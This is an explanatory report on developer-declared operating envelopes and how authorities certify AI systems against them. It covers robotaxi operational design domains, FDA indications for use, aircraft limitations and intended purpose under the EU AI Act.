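# Developer-declared operating envelopes as the basis for certifying AI systems

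## What a declared operating envelope is and what a certificate says about it

An operating envelope is the set of conditions, users and purposes for which a developer declares a system fit. Many authorities certify AI systems only against such a declaration. The developer of a driverless taxi names the roads and weather it can handle, and the developer of a program that reads medical scans names the disease and the patients. The certifier judges the system only for the declared conditions, so the certificate's value depends on how the developer defined them and whether they hold when people use the system.

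### A permit with conditions

California's robotaxis operate under certificates of this kind. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the driverless passenger service run in the state by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The approval depends on a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads. A manufacturer applying for the permit has to identify its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it designed the vehicles to operate. The DMV issues the permit if the application is complete and it judges that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

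Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the conditions. Within a mapped area, they cover all types of road, including freeways and car parks, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain, fog "and other conditions". The only weather exclusion is for driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

If C is that list and R is the level of risk the DMV will accept, the permit amounts to the claim that risk stays below R whenever C holds. In this case R is a phrase without a number, so two officials could look at the same crash record and disagree about whether it shows a risk below R.

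The permit contains nothing about driving outside C, so it is no evidence of how well a Waymo car would cope with an icy road. It is also no evidence of how often C holds. A permit for dry daylight can be sound and still be of little use in a city with wet winters.

Inside C there is an ambiguity that matters more in practice. "Risk stays below R" can refer to the average over all driving in C, or to every kind of situation that C contains. The average is a weighted sum,

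$$\text{risk}(C) = \sum_i p_i \, r_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of driving that situation $i$ makes up and $r_i$ is the risk in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that construction closures account for one mile in a thousand and that the risk there is fifty times the risk elsewhere. The average rises by only about 5%. A fleet could stay under R on average and still be a danger to every road crew it met.

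Something close to this happened within three months. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of them had just entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incursions in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Freeways were inside C, and Waymo's statement makes no exception for roadworks. The DMV called the freeway operations an imminent hazard, whatever the average over all of Waymo's driving may have been. Anyone who drafts a declaration should assume a regulator will read it the stricter way.

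A reader of a certificate has to check what was assessed as well as the conditions under which it applies. The commission's approval, for example, covers less than its title might suggest. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Commission staff answered that the DMV was responsible for the safety of the vehicles on the road, and that they could review only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements.

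### Four forms of declaration

For automated vehicles, the declaration is the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's definition covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, along with any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes this definition and criticises its loose terms. In California, the manufacturer writes the ODD and must send it in writing to the local authorities concerned; the DMV also reads it. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. ODDs differ greatly in breadth. In May 2025, the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* limited the Chinese company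 WeRide to two cities, daytime, 50 miles an hour and weather not much worse than light rain.

US device law distinguishes a medical device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which are the condition it addresses and the patients it is meant for. A program's intended use might be to help radiologists spot bleeding on brain scans, and its indications might restrict it to adults with a suspected stroke. The manufacturer writes both. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads them when it decides whether the device may go on sale, and doctors read them on the label. The manufacturer may market the device only for those indications, but a doctor may use it off label, that is, for another purpose or another kind of patient.

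In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the declared envelope is the system's intended purpose. This is the use that the provider (the party that places the system on the market under its name) intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider's marketing staff therefore write part of the legal declaration. Its readers are market surveillance authorities and deployers, the parties that use the system professionally. The intended purpose determines which of the act's rules apply to the provider, and deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use. The boundary of this envelope is less sharp than that of an ODD, because the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

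Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short document that lists the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test results and limits. Its readers are mostly other developers deciding whether to build on the model. A model card is not binding by itself, so a developer who wants to hold customers to the card's limits does so through a contractual usage policy. A court or regulator may still treat statements in the card as evidence of what the developer intended.

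### Aircraft operating limitations

Aviation used this arrangement long before anyone certified software that learns. The US rule on applications dates from 1964 and has since been amended. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Application for type certificate* (2014), a company seeking a certificate for a new aircraft engine must file a description of the design and the "proposed engine operating limitations". The FAA must then approve the limits. Its *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) requires the parts of the manual containing operating limitations, procedures and performance data to be verified, approved and kept separate from the rest. *Type certificate*, section 21.41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes the operating limitations in the certificate, along with the design.

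The last step binds the pilot. Section 91.9 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in the approved flight manual, markings and placards. The manual is specific to a make and model, and usually to a serial number. The FAA warns pilots that the general owner's manual, which it does not approve, is no substitute. Section 91.9 also contains an exception that few AI declarations come close to matching in precision. A large helicopter using a heliport built over water may briefly pass through the prohibited part of its height-speed envelope if it does so above water where it could ditch safely and it is amphibious or carries floats or similar equipment.

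All of this depends on a trained person who has read the manual, sits at the controls and can lose a licence. A driverless car has no such person, so California makes the manufacturer build the limit into the vehicle. Doctors are trained, but US law lets them depart from the label. Chatbot users have no training or licence, and few will have opened the model card. For automated ships, Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope" that adds the capabilities of human operators and the available fallbacks to the conditions in an ODD, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) recounts.

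### Routes to market

Who checks the declaration, and when, depends on the route by which a product reaches its buyers.

Under type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. The authority bases its decision on documents, audits and tests, and the maker may then build copies of the approved type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedure for fully automated vehicles. In Germany, the federal motor transport authority (KBA) grants the approvals. According to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the authority assesses the manufacturer as well as the vehicle, and an applicant needs a certificate for its safety management system. The original rules allowed only small series. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for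 large-scale deployment* (2026), an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 lifted the limit on numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authorities check afterwards, if at all. US federal vehicle safety standards work this way. California also requires a permit, which an authority decides whether to grant, relying largely on the maker's own word and evidence. Much of the permit application consists of the maker's certifications, including one that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for the state's roads.

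The usual route to market for medical AI in the United States is a premarket clearance procedure known as 510(k). The maker notifies the FDA, which clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of which came through this route. Equivalence depends partly on intended use, so the maker's declaration of that use also determines which older devices the new one can be compared with. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and a high-risk device needs full premarket approval with clinical evidence.

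The EU AI Act has providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists. The provider checks the system against the act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the system on the market without prior approval from any authority. The same company therefore writes the operating envelope and judges the system against it.

### The declared, the tested and the used envelope

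Shakeri distinguishes the ODD, a region that may contain infinitely many points, from its specification, a finite list of statements that defines the region. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and speed stays below 60 km/h. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD when all of them are true. Waymo's phrase "other conditions" would not qualify as such a statement, because nobody could determine whether it was true at a given time and place.

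The declared envelope is the region that the specification marks out. The tested envelope is the set of conditions in which someone has evidence of how the system performs, and the used envelope is the set in which people run it. Engineers derive their tests from the declaration. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that narrows the possible test scenarios to the relevant ones. The tested envelope therefore tends to lie within the declared one and to cover it thinly. For example, California's rules, adopted in April 2026, require at least 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Mishra, 2026, for Reuters). The light-vehicle miles must be driven "throughout" the intended ODD, but the provision sets only a total, with no quota for fog, night or roadworks. Where the declared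 envelope extends beyond the tested one, the certificate relies on extrapolation from the tests.

Use can be wider or narrower than the declaration. It is wider when a doctor prescribes for children a scan program that its maker declared for adults. It was narrower when Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into closed sections, although its California declaration included freeways throughout. Waymo began to restore the rides at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In its statement, Waymo reserves the right to restrict areas, hours or weather for some or all cars at any time, and such changes need no new permit as long as the cars stay within the declared limits. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing driving conditions, uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions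 in which a vehicle is to operate, as distinct from those in which it is capable of operating.

A gap of this kind limits what a safety record shows. A fleet that avoids freeways gathers no evidence about its safety on them, however many miles it drives. Even if the declared, tested and used conditions were identical, their mix could differ. The shares $p_i$ in the weighted sum above may be different in a new city or hospital than in testing, so the average risk can rise even if the risk in each condition stays the same.

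### Why regulators rely on the developer

Shakeri points out that an ODD is specific to one system and shifts with every change to its sensors or engineering. An official who looks at the finished car without the developer's knowledge of the design therefore cannot work out where its abilities end, and testing will not reveal it either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that nobody can enumerate every possible driving situation, and instead calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Someone has to draw the boundary before anyone can decide which scenarios are essential. Declaring it replaces the unanswerable question of whether a car is safe with one that a finite body of evidence can at least address.

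In return, the regulator lets the developer choose the conditions under which the system is examined, and the developer then supplies most of the evidence. California's DMV can demand more information and consult outside experts on the safety case, the maker's structured argument that the vehicle is safe. But an authority that could not have defined the envelope itself will also find it hard to notice when the envelope is wrong. Waymo included freeways in its envelope and the DMV accepted them, and the trouble with roadworks was discovered when the vehicles were already driving there.

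Certification is also weaker because systems change over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas makers of AI devices expect theirs to change. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers to file a plan of future modifications, in effect asking the FDA to clear a system that does not yet exist.

Regulators can, however, set part of the envelope themselves. California restricts driverless heavy trucks to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight, and bars them from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless those roads are on a direct route between depots, terminals and similar sites. The state could write these limits because anyone can check a truck's weight or identify a residential street. But when a limit depends on what a sensor can detect in fog, regulators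 have little choice but to start from what the developer declares.

Different regimes also bind different people to the envelope. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the system professionally, and "user" means the person who rides in it, is examined with it or talks to it.

| Regime | Maker | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | Bound: the type certificate includes the limitations | Bound: the pilot must comply with the flight manual | Passengers not bound |
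| Automated vehicles (California) | Bound: must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside the ODD | Bound through the permit, which a robotaxi company often holds itself | Passengers not bound; private owners must accept an agreement on the restrictions |
| Automated vehicles (EU type approval) | Bound: the approval covers the type as the maker described it | National traffic law decides | Passengers not bound |
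| Medical devices (US) | Bound: may market only for the authorised indications | Doctors not bound; off-label use is lawful | Patients not bound |
| High-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Bound as provider | Bound as deployer to the instructions for use | Not bound |
| Models with a model card | Bound only where other law gives the card force | Bound by contract, through the usage policy | Bound by contract, through the terms of service |

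## Writing conditions that can be measured

Two people looking at the same street at the same moment should agree on whether it lies inside a vehicle's declared envelope. Otherwise, the conditions are too vague for an assessor to test or a computer to check. Much of the drafter's work is replacing adjectives with quantities, but stating which quantities may occur together is harder.

### The operational domain and the declared part of it

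Shakeri puts the relation between an ODD and its specification into a formula. It starts from the operational domain (OD), the physical world that vehicles may meet, described by attributes such as the type of road or the presence of pedestrians. If attribute $i$ can take any value in a set $D_i$, the domain contains every combination of values:

$$\mathrm{OD} = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n.$$

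With three types of road, and pedestrians either present or absent, it has six elements. The ODD is the part of this domain in which the developer's specification is true:

$$\mathrm{ODD} = \{x \in \mathrm{OD} : \mathrm{Spec}(x) = \text{true}\}.$$

Engineers call the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain, which is a single element of the OD. The same formula can therefore serve the official who reads the declaration, the engineer who tests against it and the vehicle's software.

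A specification can exclude only what its attributes describe. If it never mentions smoke, then under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the ODD includes every level of smoke, even if the vehicle has no smoke detector. Shakeri leaves conditional rules to later work, but the formal grammar already contains "not" and "and", which are enough for simple ones. For example, "no faster than 40 km/h in rain" means the same as "not (rain and faster than 40 km/h)".

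### The ISO 34503 hierarchy

The attributes usually come from a standard list. The international list, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), sorts them under three headings. Scenery elements are fixed features such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each heading is subdivided further. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

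The list grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) used the same three headings and gave units for most of the weather conditions. *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, turned that specification into guidance on applying the international standard.

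In this hierarchy, a developer who names a broad category accepts everything beneath it. "Rain" means all rain, so a developer whose vehicle can cope only with light rain needs to declare that category, one level down, for which ISO gives a figure of less than 2.5 mm an hour. Likewise, everything inside a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. Under that rule, Waymo's mapped area included construction closures because Waymo had not excluded them. A developer who worked through either list would have had to decide whether to include them, since ISO has an entry for mobile work zones and Khastgir has one for roadworks.

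Buyers can use the list too. A city council may write an ODD into its tender for a shuttle service and compare it with what suppliers declare. It should compare them attribute by attribute, because ISO is inconsistent about which is normally larger, the ODD or the target domain (where the vehicle is to work).

The standard requires the writer of an ODD to give an objective measurement for every attribute. It doesn't set test procedures or requirements for monitoring the attributes on the road. Following the standard makes a declaration readable but doesn't show that the vehicle can do what the declaration claims.

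### Drafting an ODD for a shuttle

Suppose a small driverless shuttle serves a hospital campus and the surrounding streets. The developer's first draft of its operating envelope allows "urban roads with a normal surface, in light rain and good light, without thick fog or crowds". The table gives measurable limits for these conditions. The threshold for light rain is standard, and the other figures are invented.

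| Attribute | First draft | Measurable limit | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Urban roads | Shared spaces, car parks and minor roads with a posted limit of 30 km/h or less; no roadworks | Map checked against signs; the city's roadworks notices |
| Surface | Normal surface | Asphalt or paving, dry or wet, with standing water up to 5 mm deep; no snow or ice | Inspection before each shift; road sensor |
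| Rain | Light rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Rain gauge on the campus |
| Light | Good light | At least 20 lux at road level | Light sensor on the shuttle |
| Visibility | No thick fog | At least 200 m | Visibility sensor on the campus |
| People | No crowds | At most 20 people within 15 m | The shuttle's cameras |

The shuttle may travel at up to 25 km/h, but only at 15 km/h once rain reaches 1 mm/h. With $r$ for the rate of rain and $v$ for the shuttle's speed, that part of the specification is

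$$(r < 2.5) \land (v \le 25) \land \lnot\,(r \ge 1 \land v > 15).$$

The averaging time in the rain limit matters as much as the rate. A one-minute burst at 30 mm/h drops half a millimetre of rain. If the rest of the hour is dry, an hourly gauge records 0.5 mm/h, which counts as light rain, even though the shuttle drove through a downpour. Khastgir therefore requires a rain limit to state the interval and the area over which it applies. Even the one-minute limit depends on a single gauge, and rain can vary over tens of metres.

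The limit on the number of people has a different defect. The shuttle counts them with the same cameras and software that the limit is meant to protect. If these miss people in a crowd, the count will be too low, and the shuttle can exceed the limit without detecting it. A camera on a lamp post would give an independent count, at some cost.

Numeric limits can also be misstated or left out. One sample declaration in Khastgir allows bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius under two millimetres. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, which would allow bends with a radius of more than 500 m. Another sample, from a real trial of driverless pods in London's Olympic Park, limits rain to 10 mm/h and wind to 15 m/s. But its checklist version allows snow on the ground in "small depths only", without a figure, and its prose version allows snow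 with no depth limit. An assessor who received both versions would not know which one the developer meant to be bound by.

### Combinations

Suppose the drafter divides each of the six attributes in the table into four levels. For rain these could be none, under 1 mm/h, from 1 to 2.5 mm/h, and 2.5 mm/h or more. There are then $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. If three levels of each attribute are within the limits, the declaration covers $3^6 = 729$ of them.

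One of the 729 combines the worst permitted level of every condition: rain just under 2.5 mm/h, light at 20 lux, 5 mm of standing water, visibility of 200 m and 20 people around the vehicle, on the most difficult type of road allowed. The developer has declared the shuttle fit to operate in this combination, perhaps without having considered it.

Limits on single attributes cannot remove such a case without removing others. Suppose the shuttle copes with the heaviest permitted rain and with the dimmest permitted light, but not with both together. The two occur together in $3^4 = 81$ combinations. A drafter who can only limit one attribute at a time must exclude one of the two levels altogether, which leaves 486 combinations and excludes 162 that the shuttle can handle, whereas a clause that excludes only the pair leaves 648.

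The format of the declaration affects whether anyone writes that clause. A checklist is easy to fill in, but Khastgir points out that it may not capture dependencies, such as a vehicle that can use motorways only in dry weather. Setting limits for each attribute separately also makes thin testing look thorough, because three test drives could cover every permitted level of every attribute and still leave 726 combinations untried.

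### Machine-readable declarations

When an operational design domain (ODD) has hundreds of attributes, nobody can check their combinations by eye. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and software firms, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a standard format for ODDs, on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). A developer can write the ODD as a spreadsheet, as a YAML text file or in a language for test scenarios, and translate between these forms.

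The requirements came from an earlier concept paper, in which ASAM asked for a format that places every situation either inside or outside the ODD and makes units compulsory. Without stated units and thresholds, two developers could both exclude "heavy rain" and mean different weather. In one of the paper's examples, heavy rain starts at 5 mm/h with drops over a millimetre across, whereas in the British classes it starts at 7.6 mm/h regardless of drop size.

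*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a YAML declaration into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In the paper's example, a parking assistant's ODD allows parking spaces that are on a curve and longer than 12 m. It excludes any space that has a puddle or snow on it and also lies on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. When given a snow-covered 13 m space on a curve and on the hard shoulder, the solver found that no values could satisfy the formula, so the space was outside the ODD. The same check, run without any current conditions, shows whether a declaration contradicts itself and so permits nothing.

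The example also shows how much one connecting word can affect which spaces are allowed. Snow rules out a space only if the space is also badly placed, so a snow-covered space off the road is allowed. An icy space on the shoulder is also allowed, because ice is not on the list. Missing data can also lead to a space being allowed. The solver looks for any values that satisfy the conditions, so if it receives no surface reading, it can use the value for a dry surface. Such queries take seconds, and a drafter should run them before an authority does, but only someone who knows the vehicle can judge whether the answers are what the developer intended.

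### Drafting choices

A drafter can define the area by naming places on a map or by describing types of road. Anyone can check a position against a map, and the developer may have driven every street on it. But streets change, and the mapped area still includes whatever the city later builds or digs up there. Descriptions such as "minor roads with a limit of 30 km/h" adjust automatically, so a street is excluded if the council raises its limit to 50. They also work in a new city, provided somebody classifies its streets. Because names for types of road differ between countries, ISO requires the drafter to define each one used. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Volkswagen's Andreas Richter noted at ASAM's 2026 seminar that the industry is not always clear about the difference between an ODD and a service area. The safest wording requires the vehicle to be both inside the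 mapped area and on a road that fits the description.

A developer can measure either the condition that causes trouble or a proxy for it. Cameras can fail in the dark, so a limit in lux is close to the cause. Khastgir counts anything above 2,000 lux as day and anything below 1 lux as night, with low light in between. "Daytime", as in WeRide's Californian permit, is a proxy that a police officer can check with a watch, but it doesn't account for the dark in a tunnel or under a thundercloud. Sometimes only a proxy is available. Snowfall rates are hard to measure meaningfully, so the British classes go by how far a person can see: more than 1 km in light snow, less than 500 m in heavy snow. Visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so it is a poor guide to what radar detects. A developer who relies on a proxy should supply evidence that it tracks the sensor's performance,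 and set the limit with some margin.

Finally, the drafter has to decide how to treat conditions the declaration doesn't mention. A permissive declaration puts everything on the list of attributes inside the ODD unless the text excludes it, while a restrictive one puts everything outside unless the text includes it. ASAM warns that under permissive wording, a developer who forgets to mention lane width has claimed that a car of normal size can drive in a lane 1.5 m wide. Restrictive wording makes the text longer, and forgetting something harmless, such as bollards, can put the vehicle outside its ODD on every street.

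ASAM's working group wanted a format that allows both permissive and restrictive wording. Where an authority relies on the text, restrictive wording is the better default, because an omission then limits the developer's service rather than exposing the public to an untested condition. Exclusions are still useful within an inclusion, as in "minor roads, except at roadworks". No default covers a hazard missing from the list of attributes, and ASAM accepts that no list will ever be exhaustive.

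### An indications statement taken apart

Medical declarations are written in prose. On 11 February 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised Ultrasound AI's Delivery Date AI through the De Novo route (DEN250007). The software analyses ultrasound images from a pregnancy and predicts when the woman will give birth. Its indications for use contain most of what such a declaration needs.

| Element | What the indications contain | Whether somebody can check it |
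|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A predicted delivery date | Yes, after the birth |
| Patients: age and pregnancy | Women of 18 or over carrying one fetus | Yes, from the records and the scan |
| Patients: stage | From 14 weeks 0 days to 36 weeks 6 days | Only roughly |
| Patients: need | No "reliable" estimated delivery date | In part |
| Exclusions | None listed; twins and patients under 18 fall outside by implication | Yes, for those two |
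| Inputs | Raw ultrasound images of the pregnancy | Only the type of image; no machine, view or quality |
| User | Healthcare practitioners | Yes, by licence; no specialty named |
| Role in the decision | An "aid in clinical judgment", alongside standard methods | No |

The limit on gestational age is the weakest, although it looks the most precise. It is stated to the day, but the software is for women whose dates are uncertain. The indications call for confirmation by clinical signs such as the height of the womb or a detectable heartbeat, which cannot distinguish a pregnancy of 36 weeks and 6 days from one of 37 weeks. A limit on something the user can measure, such as the size of the fetus on the scan, would be easier to apply.

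The clause about unreliable dates presents three bullet points as reasons why a woman lacks a reliable date, but the third, confirmation that the pregnancy is within the window, is a separate condition. The first two are an unreliable record of her last period, for instance because of irregular cycles or recent hormonal contraception, and the lack of an ultrasound before 14 weeks. It is unclear whether both must apply. A woman with irregular cycles who had an early scan meets only the first. She probably falls outside the clause, since the scan should have given her a reliable date, but a reader has to work that out. The clause also doesn't define "recent" in months.

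Even the purpose is harder to check than it looks. If a doctor induces labour, the date of birth reflects the doctor's decision, which the software's prediction may have influenced.

An inspector could not tell from a patient's file whether a doctor treated the output as an aid or simply adopted it. A drafter could replace the phrase with a requirement that leaves a record, such as having the clinician enter an estimate of the stage of pregnancy before the software displays its date. The risk is real here, because the FDA lists misreading the output as the age of the fetus among the device's hazards.

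The conditions that the FDA attached to the authorisation cover some of what the indications omit. The labelling must describe the compatible scanners and imaging protocols, and situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also make clear that the output is not intended to assess the risk of premature birth, and the software must display that limit on screen. An assessor therefore has to read the indications and the labelling together. AuntMinnie's *Ultrasound AI nets U.S. FDA clearance for delivery date prediction AI* reports that the product works with most existing ultrasound machines, but a hospital needs the detail in the labelling to know whether its own machine is one of them.

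### Envelopes at the level of the data

The shuttle's ODD describes streets and the indications describe patients, but a trained model's input is numbers from a camera or a scanner. The model can fail when those numbers differ from its training data, even if the street or the patient is within the declared limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants an ODD for the machine-learning component as well as a declared domain for the whole system. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the component's ODD has to state the conditions under which the component must work as expected and provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data".

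A developer might declare that an aircraft's landing system is for daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The ODD of a component that finds the runway in a camera image would break this domain down into quantities that affect the image, such as distance, viewing angle, the height of the sun and the contrast between runway and grass. It would also include quantities a pilot would not mention, such as blur and dirt on the lens. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) takes this approach and contrasts it with the scenario-based ODDs of self-driving cars. It describes the dimensions a developer can use to capture the parameters and categorizes the data a component may encounter in operation, using an aircraft's flight envelope as the example.

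The developer then has to show that the data cover the ODD. In its guidance, EASA asks for both representative data and verification that leaves no gap in any dimension, and these requirements conflict. If 100,000 images are collected in the proportions real flights would produce, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 images appears about ten times, too few to show much about performance. If the images are instead spread evenly over 4,096 combinations, each gets about 24, but the collection no longer reflects how often each combination occurs, so an average error rate computed from it would be misleading. A usable declaration therefore needs the range of each parameter, the combinations that matter and an estimate of how common they are.

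EASA is still turning this into rules. It opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a September 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and for controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data.

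A further draft of EASA's guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The component produces its own training data as it acts, usually in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of images to compare with the ODD. The developer would instead have to show that the simulator covered the whole declared range and that its output resembles what the sensors on a real aircraft would record.

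## How the declared purpose decides which rules apply

The declaration also determines which rules a system must meet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a program that assesses creditworthiness. The program is not high-risk under the EU AI Act if its provider intends it only for companies. If the provider also intends it for private borrowers, the same program is high-risk and subject to many duties. In the United States, the rules for a wristband that estimates blood pressure depend on whether its maker sells it for fitness or for monitoring hypertension. A maker can therefore choose many of its obligations by how it describes the product. Regulators have to decide how much weight to give that description when the design, the advertising or the customers' behaviour suggests a different purpose.

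### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(12) of the act, a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" specified in the provider's materials. Article 6 sets out two routes by which that purpose can make a system high-risk. Reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 3(13)) falls outside the intended purpose, so the possibility of misuse alone does not make a system high-risk.

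Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Much medical software is high-risk under this rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, makes this classification depend more on the declared purpose. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems used solely for convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components. But if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever its maker calls it.

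Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, so a use missing from it is not high-risk by this route, however harmful it might be. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, and the classification does not depend on whether anyone has yet used the system for the listed purpose.

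Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for Annex I products. The omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

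### An exemption that providers claim for themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it meets any one of four conditions. No authority approves the exemption in advance. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, and its draft gives examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't.

| Condition | May qualify | Does not qualify |
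|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Replacing a finished plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
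| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

All four exemptions describe systems that do not materially influence a decision, and a small change in function can make an exempt system high-risk. A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt in the draft. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who gets the job.

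A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting who would make a good employee is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule covers recruiters as well as applicants, so software that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' past hiring decisions could meet condition (c) but loses the exemption if it also evaluates their personal characteristics.

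Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category either, because the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider also cannot split a hiring system into modules and exempt each one. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as a single system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

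A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment describes the intended purpose and explains why the use is on the Annex III list, which condition applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the legislators kept it and shortened the form. They deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. Buyers can therefore still see which condition a provider relies on, but not why. National authorities can request the full assessment, so the change mainly affects researchers, journalists and buyers.

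### Broad descriptions and bare exclusions

Classification is harder for products that can do almost any office task. Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, cover how providers describe these products. Under paragraph 11, the description should state the system's scope unambiguously and include each context in which the provider expects people to use it.

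Under paragraph 12, if the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Under the same paragraph, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning promotes that use. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the judgement and the market surveillance authorities supervise it.

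Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies that they cannot rely on disclaimers if people will realistically use the system for high-risk purposes. This advice is prudent but goes further than the draft. In paragraph 12, an exclusion fails because the provider's own conduct contradicts it. A provider that clearly excludes hiring in every document and never promotes that use has not extended its intended purpose just because some customers ignore the limit.

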